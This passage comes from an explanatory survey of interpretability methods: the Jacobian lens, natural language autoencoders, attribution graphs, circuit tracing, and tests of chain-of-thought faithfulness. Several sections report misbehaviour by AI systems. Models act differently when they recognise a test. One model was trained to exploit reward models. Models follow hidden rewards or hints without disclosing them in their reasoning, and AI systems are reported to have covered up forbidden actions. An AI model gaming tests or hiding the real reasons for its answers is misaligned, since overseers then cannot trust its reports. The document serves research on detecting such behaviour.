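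The intermediate results of longer calculations also appeared in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens first, then 42 about eight layers later on a 100-layer scale, and 49 only in the final layers. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, "fight" appeared in the lens before it wrote the second line, which ended in "the coming fight". When researchers replaced this internal "fight" with "light", the line ended in "the morning light", so the change also affected the word before the rhyme.

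The researchers also used the lens to test what probes had found. They built probes for unspoken concepts without using the lens, then split each probe's direction into a part made of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers held the lens readings for the concept at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. Most of what the probes had detected therefore had little effect on the answer except through the small part the lens could read.

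### What the lens leaves out

A word can appear in the lens without affecting how the model performs the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens for every task, and they replaced it with "French" in the activations. When asked for the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in fluent Spanish. *J-Space*, an explanatory article about the research, describes the model as having two routes for using the same fact.

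A model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear. Claude answered 46, and swapping from the forties to the sixties changed its answer to 65.

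To test how much the model depends on the readable part, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unspoken step, but barely affected it on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, probably because the written steps replaced the ones it would otherwise have kept in its activations.

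A reading consists of single entries in the model's vocabulary. A concept such as "prompt injection", a hidden instruction planted in a text that a model reads, therefore appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The readings also omit how concepts fit together, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which belongs to which. The researchers can't make sense of some readings, and in roughly the first third of the layers most are noise. They don't think watching the lens would catch every harmful plan, since a well-practised plan might never appear in the readings.

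Nanda found the main evidence convincing, and his team tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. They reproduced the results on translation and spelling mistakes but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because the model was weaker or the team made a mistake. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that these questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, which the model may store close together. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations but to give many false alarms.

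The Jacobian lens did worse than the older logit lens on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. In the test reported in *J-Lens*, the logit lens ranked the correct next word higher at all eleven layers compared, even after the tester fitted the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30. Gurnee and colleagues had studied large commercial models and left open whether small ones organise their activations the same way.

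The original lens calculates backwards from the last layer, so errors can build up before it reaches the early ones. *R-lens*, a later paper, reduces these errors by holding certain quantities fixed during the backward calculation. Given "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the new lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the original did not show it until layer 14. At least some of the early layers' apparent emptiness therefore came from errors in the original lens.

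In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a further refinement, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original gives every position in the sample texts equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mainly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also includes the correction from the R-lens and filters out stray words. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier version. There were soon so many variants that mischief (2026) drew up a family tree of them in November, in *the logit lens zoo*.

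Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable part of the activations to the "global workspace" in one theory of human consciousness, but they take no position on whether a model has experiences.

### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words cannot express "the user is writing in English but probably grew up speaking Russian". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such descriptions with two other language models. One receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

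Both start as copies of the model under study, and the researchers first train them on summaries of texts so that they begin with readable English. The two then train together to make the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations small. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

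A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The pairs of models scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

A high score shows that the text carries information about the activation, but the researchers also wanted to know whether a reader could learn something true from it. They devised five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain and checked whether that information could be recovered from the text. Test scores rose during training on all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

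The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without mentioning it. Nobody can directly observe what a model has recognised, so they varied the circumstances. The descriptions mentioned testing less often when the researchers made a test more realistic, and more often when they strengthened activations associated with being tested. This supports using the descriptions to compare situations, but a 20% rate of mentions does not mean that the model assigned a 20% probability to being in a test.

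### Why a good reconstruction can come from false text

The training objective does not reward truth. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, an outside critique, points out that the objective does not require the text to be readable either. The two models could in principle develop a private code in which "mouse" meant "self-employed". The researchers looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly less accurate, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

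False details are a more serious problem, because they can make the reconstruction better. Suppose an activation is (1, 0.1), where the first number stands for Korean court history and the second for a particular king. From the accurate phrase "Korean court records", the second model might rebuild (0.8, 0), with a squared error of 0.05. If the text also named the wrong king, the name would strengthen the court history theme, and the model might rebuild (1, −0.1), with a squared error of 0.04.

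In a similar real case, the description of a passage about Korean historical records referred to a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Across many texts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring word fragments were also more likely to be right. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but not reliably enough to identify individual errors. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

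These checks cover claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can compare with the text itself. A claim that the model "suspects a trick" can't be checked this way. The model that writes the descriptions can also draw its own conclusions, so it might infer a suspicion that the activation never contained.

Researchers can test some of these claims by intervening in the network. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the text description of one activation so that it referred to a penalty instead of a reward. They rebuilt the activation from both versions of the text and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not specify which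 number to write, so the description had probably captured something that influenced the model's choice. However, small changes to the prompt could also reverse the model's tendency to give even numbers.

The descriptions have also led researchers to faults they had not thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and in one case before the message contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

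### What each method could miss or invent

| Method | What it could miss | What it could invent |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Any property nobody chose to look for | A role for information the network ignores, or a property that is only correlated with what it represents |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features missing from its dictionary | A feature that reflects the sparsity penalty, or a name that fits only its strongest examples |
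| Jacobian lens | Concepts without a short name, relations between concepts, and well-practised steps | Stray words, especially in early layers |
| Natural language autoencoder | Anything the description leaves out or cannot put into words | Specific details, and conclusions the network never reached |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared two of the methods on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden fault. It had been trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models gave this high scores. The researchers asked an AI agent to find the reason for this behaviour. Using a sparse autoencoder, the agent found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. It could find that connection with a natural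 language autoencoder, even without access to the training data.

Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual habits. Describing an activation also takes about 500 tokens (word fragments) of new text, so describing every position in a long conversation is impractical. The Jacobian lens needs only one multiplication by a fixed matrix at each layer, plus the model's usual final step. An investigator could use it to scan a whole conversation, read full descriptions at the few positions that look unusual, and then change those activations to see whether the output changes accordingly.

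Even if one of these methods produced the reading "excess debt" for the refused applicant, she would still need to know how that value led to her score. Nanda distinguishes finding a network's variables from finding its algorithm, and regards the Jacobian lens as mainly a tool for finding variables. The readings 21, 42 and 49 show the order of Opus 4.5's steps, but not how it doubled 21.

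## Tracing how one step leads to the next

To explain how Opus 4.5 doubled 21, researchers would have to find out which activations produced the 42. They use interventions for this, because one activation can come before another without affecting it. The standard intervention is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another.

### Copying one activation across

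The refused applicant has a surplus of 2, an excess debt of 1 and a score of 1. Someone with the same income who owes 10,000 instead of 30,000 has a surplus of 4, no excess debt and a score of 8.

To patch the loan network, a researcher runs it on the refused applicant again, but overwrites an activation with the other person's value just before the network computes the last line:

| Copied from the other person | Last line | Score | Share of the gap closed |
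|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2·2 − 3·1 | 1 | 0% |
| Surplus | 2·4 − 3·1 | 5 | 57% |
| Excess debt | 2·2 − 3·0 | 4 | 43% |
| Both | 2·4 − 3·0 | 8 | 100% |

The two people differ only in debt, so a Shapley attribution would assign all seven points to debt. Patching shows that four of those points pass through the surplus neuron and three through the excess-debt neuron.

As with attributions, the result depends on the choice of comparison. If the other person owed 20,000, copying the surplus would add two points and copying the excess debt would add three, so the excess debt would look more important.

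An activation may still matter even if patching it doesn't change the output. If two neurons both recorded the surplus and the next layer used whichever was larger, lowering one would have no effect, because the other would still supply the value. Large networks often compensate for damage in similar ways, which researchers call self-repair. In a network with many layers, a patch can also affect the output through many routes, so to test a single connection, researchers have to hold the other routes at their original values.

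### A network that adds by turning a circle

With enough patience, researchers can trace a very small network almost completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a one-layer transformer trained on clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The network's clock had 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113, or 37.

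The network learned to represent each number as an angle. At frequency 14, consecutive numbers are 14 × 360° / 113, or about 44.6°, apart. After removing full turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. Adding the numbers means adding their angles, which gives 210.3°, the same angle as 37.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. Its first table of weights converts each number into the cosine and sine of its angle, and later layers combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:

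cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

For this sum, the cosine is (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, and the sine is (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504. These are the coordinates of the point at 210.3°. The last layer then gives each possible answer, at angle C, a score of

cos(A + B) · cos C + sin(A + B) · sin C = cos(A + B − C)

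This is 1 when C matches the total and less otherwise. At frequency 14, however, 45 is only about 3° away from 37 and scores 0.998. The network solves this problem by using five frequencies and adding up the scores. If all five count equally, the totals are far apart:

| Frequency | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
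| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Several tests support this account. Removing the five frequencies from the network left it no better than chance, but removing all the others made it slightly more accurate. Replacing its output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines cut its loss on new sums to about a fifth. The first table of weights also contained a sixth frequency, which a probe would have detected even though later layers hardly used it to produce the answer.

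The trace also explained the network's grokking. The network was trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it soon got all of those right while still failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the rest rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues measured the rotation method separately and found that it had been growing steadily long before this jump, which came while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. A developer who watched only the accuracy on new sums would have seen no sign of the method while it was forming.

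*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines why training finds these frequencies. It studies a simpler network and attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features that happen to start with favourable random weights come to dominate the others. For this one task, researchers can therefore begin to explain how the network learns its method as well as how it reaches an answer.

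A complete trace of one network may not accurately describe another that gives the same answers. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism. They called the rotation method the Clock and the alternative the Pizza.

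The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers' points on the circle. For 100 and 50 at frequency 14, the midpoint lies in the direction 105.1°, which is half the total's angle of 210.3°, so the network can compute the total from the direction alone. But the points for 50 and 54 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is only 0.014 from the centre of the circle. Its direction is then hard to read, and the network has to rely on other frequencies. Researchers can therefore tell the methods apart by checking whether the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, as it does in the Pizza method but not in the Clock.

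The 2025 paper proposes that such circuits are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. That would help researchers who want to know what networks tend to learn, but someone explaining a particular network's answer would still need to know which version that network uses.

### Plans in networks that play games

The addition network wasn't built for practical use. Networks that play games are a harder test, because they learn a difficult skill and may use a mixture of methods. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible, and planning ahead helps.

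Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in simulator of the game or a program for searching through moves. The researchers trained probes for concepts a plan would need, such as the direction in which the player will later push a box off a given square. They then watched plans form in the network's activations and found that editing those plans changed what the network did.

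The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares at the same time. They appeared at the point in training when the network began to play better with extra computing time. This fits the idea that the network uses the time to plan, since extra time would do little to improve memorised responses.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The full program searches through many continuations, but the network on its own proposes a move in a single forward pass. It might do this by looking ahead to future moves or only by recognising familiar patterns.

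The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes patching easy to interpret. The researchers slightly altered puzzles that had one clearly best line of play so that the best move changed. They ran the network on both versions and patched one square at a time, copying its activations from the altered run into the original. Some of the largest drops in the odds of the right move came from patching squares where a piece would land later in the line, after the opponent's reply. A probe could also predict the player's second move in the line with 92% accuracy, and some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

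This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead and that the network solved, so the results do not show how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game. The researchers also couldn't say exactly how the mechanism works, or whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this varies greatly between positions.

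A network can also look ahead correctly and then choose a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined "forgotten" puzzles, where the solution appeared partway through the network but was not its final choice. To find out whether the look-ahead had failed, the researchers repeated Jenner's interventions and measured the change in the odds of the right move. They used odds because a fall in probability from 2% to 1% is tiny in percentage points but roughly halves the odds. They concluded that look-ahead was working, but that the network's learned preferences about moves had overridden it. Someone who predicted the network's move from the look-ahead mechanism would have been wrong about these puzzles.

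### Attribution graphs

Large language models are far too big for anyone to trace as completely as the addition network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes a way to trace part of the path to a single answer. The result is called an attribution graph, a diagram made for one prompt, the text given to the model. Its points are mostly features, and its arrows show how much each point raised or lowered another.

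The strength of an arrow is the activation at its start multiplied by the weight of the connection. In the loan network, the refused applicant's graph would have an arrow of 2 × 2 = +4 from the surplus to the score and one of 1 × −3 = −3 from the excess debt to the score. The arrows into the score add up to its value, 1.

Because features in a language model often share neurons, the researchers first built a more readable copy, called the replacement model. It keeps the attention heads but replaces the blocks of neurons that process information at each position in the text with a large dictionary of features. Only a few of these features are active at a time. They predict a block's output from its input, so they can take over its part of the calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself.

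The copy is imperfect. For a small 18-layer model, the best copy predicted the same next word fragment as the original on only half of the test prompts. The copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of about 22%.

To trace a particular answer, the researchers correct the copy by adding error terms. If the original neurons add 5 to some activation and the features add only 4, an error term adds the missing 1. They also keep the attention heads focused on the same parts of the text as in the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it doesn't show that the copy reached the answer in the same way. An error term has arrows going out but none coming in, so it can't be traced back to earlier steps.

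Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts that matter least. It ignores plus and minus signs and converts the arrows into each point to shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies the shares along every path to the output and adds up the paths. If A is the table of shares, the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers single arrows, A² covers paths of two arrows, and so on.

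In the loan network, the surplus has 4/7 of the influence on the applicant's score and the excess debt has 3/7. The surplus is 5 − 3, so income gets 5/8 of its influence and debt gets 3/8. The excess debt is 3 − 2, so debt gets 3/5 of its influence and the fixed threshold of 20,000 gets 2/5. Multiplying the shares along each path and adding the two paths from debt gives debt 47% of the influence, income 36% and the threshold 17%.

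A program that kept only the strongest sources until they covered 80% would drop the threshold, although her score would be six points lower without it. Pruning makes a graph readable but can remove a step that somebody needs to know about. In one of Ameisen's examples, the default setting left 55 points in the graph and a completeness score of 0.70, while a setting that pruned less left 236 points and a score of 0.87. The researchers then group similar features by hand and name each group.

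### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that the state is Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph showed both a two-step path and a more direct one. In the two-step path, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a group that pushes the model to name some capital. The "Texas" features and this group then activated features for writing "Austin". The more direct path led from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

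The researchers tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

The researchers then ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the model's "California" features. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have led to California's capital. The swap supports the arrow from Texas to Austin, and suppressing "Dallas" supports the arrow from Dallas to Texas.

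Replacing Texas with a place other than a US state sometimes required a stronger change, so the circuit may be better suited to states than to places in general.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed several paths running in parallel. One used only the last digits, matching a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. Others estimated the total, with different degrees of precision, at around 92. The final layers combined these results into 95. Nothing in the graph resembled the usual method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

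When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model's estimate of the sum's size hardly changed, but it confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 + 9, which ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The separate paths are well supported, but the graph did not predict every answer exactly.

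A feature such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" may look like an odd thing to learn, but the model needs some step of this kind. Each feature adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second, and is active if the total is positive. Suppose a single feature tried to detect sums of 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Those two totals use the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so

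total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model avoids this by first detecting particular combinations of digits and then grouping those that give the same result.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already described language models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", rules of thumb that each narrow down the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules and added the connections between them, which they call a "graph of heuristics". Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark started by studying how models represent numbers and found a method closer to the Clock, with separate calculations for a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100.

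These accounts overlap, since a number's remainder after division by 10 is its last digit. But some of the features Ameisen's team found, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit the Clock. The team also warns that its features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation, and more than one circuit can account for the same behaviour.

Arithmetic is also unusually easy to check, because the researchers could run every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each feature was active. This exposed several mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common with vaguer subjects, such as the many reasons a model might refuse a request, where nobody can list every case.

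### Where the trail runs out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter and cover only a small part of what the model did. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the rhyming poems they studied. In the other poems, the model may have improvised, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

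Many failures occur because the method takes as given which earlier words the attention heads draw on, without explaining why. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later broke off at "Aunt", and the model correctly continued with "Sally". The graph showed that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not that the model used that mention because "Aunt" came just before "Sally" there. When the model answered "(B) 1945" for the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed little more than that B was the right option, and not how the model had identified the right year.

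Error terms can also hide how one step leads to the next. When a user disguised a request for harmful software with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Almost every point on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

The graphs are also more reliable over short distances. When the researchers made the same change in the copy and the original, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with each layer. A single link between nearby features is therefore easier to trust than a long chain of links, unless somebody has tested the chain on the original model.

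Other researchers can now try the method with a free library that Anthropic announced in May 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the library's graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial models.

### Two laboratories change their aims

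Neel Nanda, who had led the work on the addition network, later ran the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, he and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress. Feature dictionaries left large errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and self-repair made interventions hard to interpret. Models had also begun to write out long reasoning and call outside tools many times, so a trace of one forward pass covered less and less of what they did.

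The team now prefers to pick a practical problem and try the simplest method first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests but often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had corrected a misleading test result without knowing how the model recognised tests or how doing so changed its behaviour.

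One reader objected that choosing projects this way would steer people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. The team calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not rule out that it could work with more time.

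Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had moved from trying to understand networks fully towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change was mostly a response to urgent problems. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing.

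Both decisions are about how best to use researchers' time, and neither shows that large networks are impossible to explain. A bank also has a different goal from a laboratory that wants to stop dangerous behaviour, because the bank has to justify its model's decisions. Subtracting a direction can change what a model does, but it would not give a refused applicant a reason for the decision.

The strongest recent case for continuing comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had given up on individual neurons too soon. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, about 90% of neurons had one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activations were counted separately. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.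 In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that fewer than 2% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

Cammarata thinks that much apparent superposition comes from neurons gradually extending what they detect to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only in its final form might think it combined unrelated things. If this is the usual pattern, researchers could trace the original network directly, without a replacement model or its error terms.

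Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the audit includes. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues show that superposition can happen, so the disagreement is about how common it is in real models. Even readable neurons would not be a complete explanation, because the loan network's two neurons together produce a pattern that neither produces alone.

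Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then gave more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one type of model, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but pointed out that people wanted to understand these models largely because they can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. The 2.9% rise is an average, and the effect could be much larger on the rare prompts where a model does something dangerous.

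## Using the reasoning a language model writes down

Anyone can read the text a language model writes, whereas reading its activations takes special tools. Most leading models now write out their working, called the chain of thought, before answering a hard question, sometimes for many pages. It leads step by step to an answer in ordinary language, so it looks like the readable inference path that neural networks otherwise lack. If a bank used a language model to assess loans, a refused applicant might read in the chain of thought that her debt was too large for her income, but she couldn't tell from this alone whether her debt led to the refusal.

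### How written steps extend a calculation

A language model produces one word fragment per forward pass. The program that runs the model adds this fragment to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text. A model that has written "4 + 17 = 21" can therefore take the 21 from the text when a later step requires doubling it.

Writing helps because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. If a model has 100 layers, and each step of a calculation takes 20 of them and needs the result of the previous step, a single forward pass can complete only five steps. Later passes can use activations saved from earlier ones, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced. A result that first appears in the last layer can therefore reach the first layer only as written text, so a six-step calculation has to go through the text at least once.

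The text can therefore be part of the inference path, as the surplus and the excess debt are in the loan network. If somebody changed the written 21 to 22, a model that relied on it would then get 44 and, after adding 7, 51 instead of 49.

But the text never shows the whole path to an answer, because an opaque forward pass produces each fragment. "4 + 17 = 21" does not show how the model added the two numbers. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but its attribution graph showed no such step. A model can also take steps without writing them down, as the Jacobian lens showed for Opus 4.5. Each fragment also carries little information. Choosing one from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most as much as 17 yes-or-no answers, while the activations behind that choice are thousands of numbers in every layer.

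### Text the answer depends on

A model's activations may already determine its answer before it writes any reasoning, in which case the reasoning justifies the answer without affecting it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this post-hoc reasoning and look for it by altering the written reasoning.

Researchers gave a model with 175 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from eight sets and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, usually about four sentences long. They then cut off each chain of thought after each of its sentences and made the model answer immediately. In another test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

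One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%. This was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was slightly closer. Its answer to this question clearly depended on the written reasoning.

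The results varied widely between sets of questions. The last two columns are averages over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake:

| Questions | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic puzzles | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Mixed exam questions | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
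| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model needed its written steps for algebra but hardly used them for easy science questions. On the logic puzzles, the steps changed many answers, but about as many became wrong as became right, so overall accuracy barely changed.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the model used the time spent writing to do some other calculation. They replaced the chain of thought with dots, up to the same length, and accuracy did not rise. Rewording the chain of thought also made little difference, so its benefit probably came from the ordinary meaning of the text rather than a code hidden in the choice of words.

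Testing whether an answer depends on a model's written reasoning does not show whether the text gives the true reason. An applicant's debt might lead a model to refuse her before it writes a paragraph about the debt. Cutting the paragraph would not change the decision, even though the reason in it is correct. In another case, her postcode might affect which facts the model writes down, and those facts might lead to the refusal. Cutting the text would then change the decision, so the text would pass the test without mentioning the postcode.

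*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports this distinction. When models already strongly favoured an answer, they mostly gave it with or without written reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where their initial preference was weak.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought leaves out a reason by adding one to the question and checking whether it appears. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought.

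Those models weren't specially trained to reason at length. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two that were, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so a longer one isn't necessarily more complete. In another experiment, training made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

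Young extended the test to 12 freely downloadable models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint attributed this option to a Stanford professor and another to a stolen answer key. Whenever a model switched to the hinted option, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the first model's chain of thought showed that it had relied on the hint.

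Models passed in 70% of 10,276 such cases, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference, and the kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79% of the time, the professor 54%, and a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 36%.

These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, compared with 39% earlier, but Young's hints were more explicit, the definition of an acknowledgement was broader, and the model itself may have changed. The judging method also affects the results. When the same texts were judged by searching for keywords and sending unclear cases to a panel of three models, the overall figure rose from 70% to 83%, and the figure for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68% to 99%. A statement such as "this model is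 25% faithful" therefore means little unless it specifies the hints and the judging method.

The test can also wrongly count a chain of thought as unfaithful when the model's answer changes to the hinted option by chance, since the hint then had no influence to report. Such cases are probably a small part of the total, because the hints changed between 20% and 45% of each model's answers. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* notes that, in an earlier study, models switched to the hinted option significantly more often than to the others.

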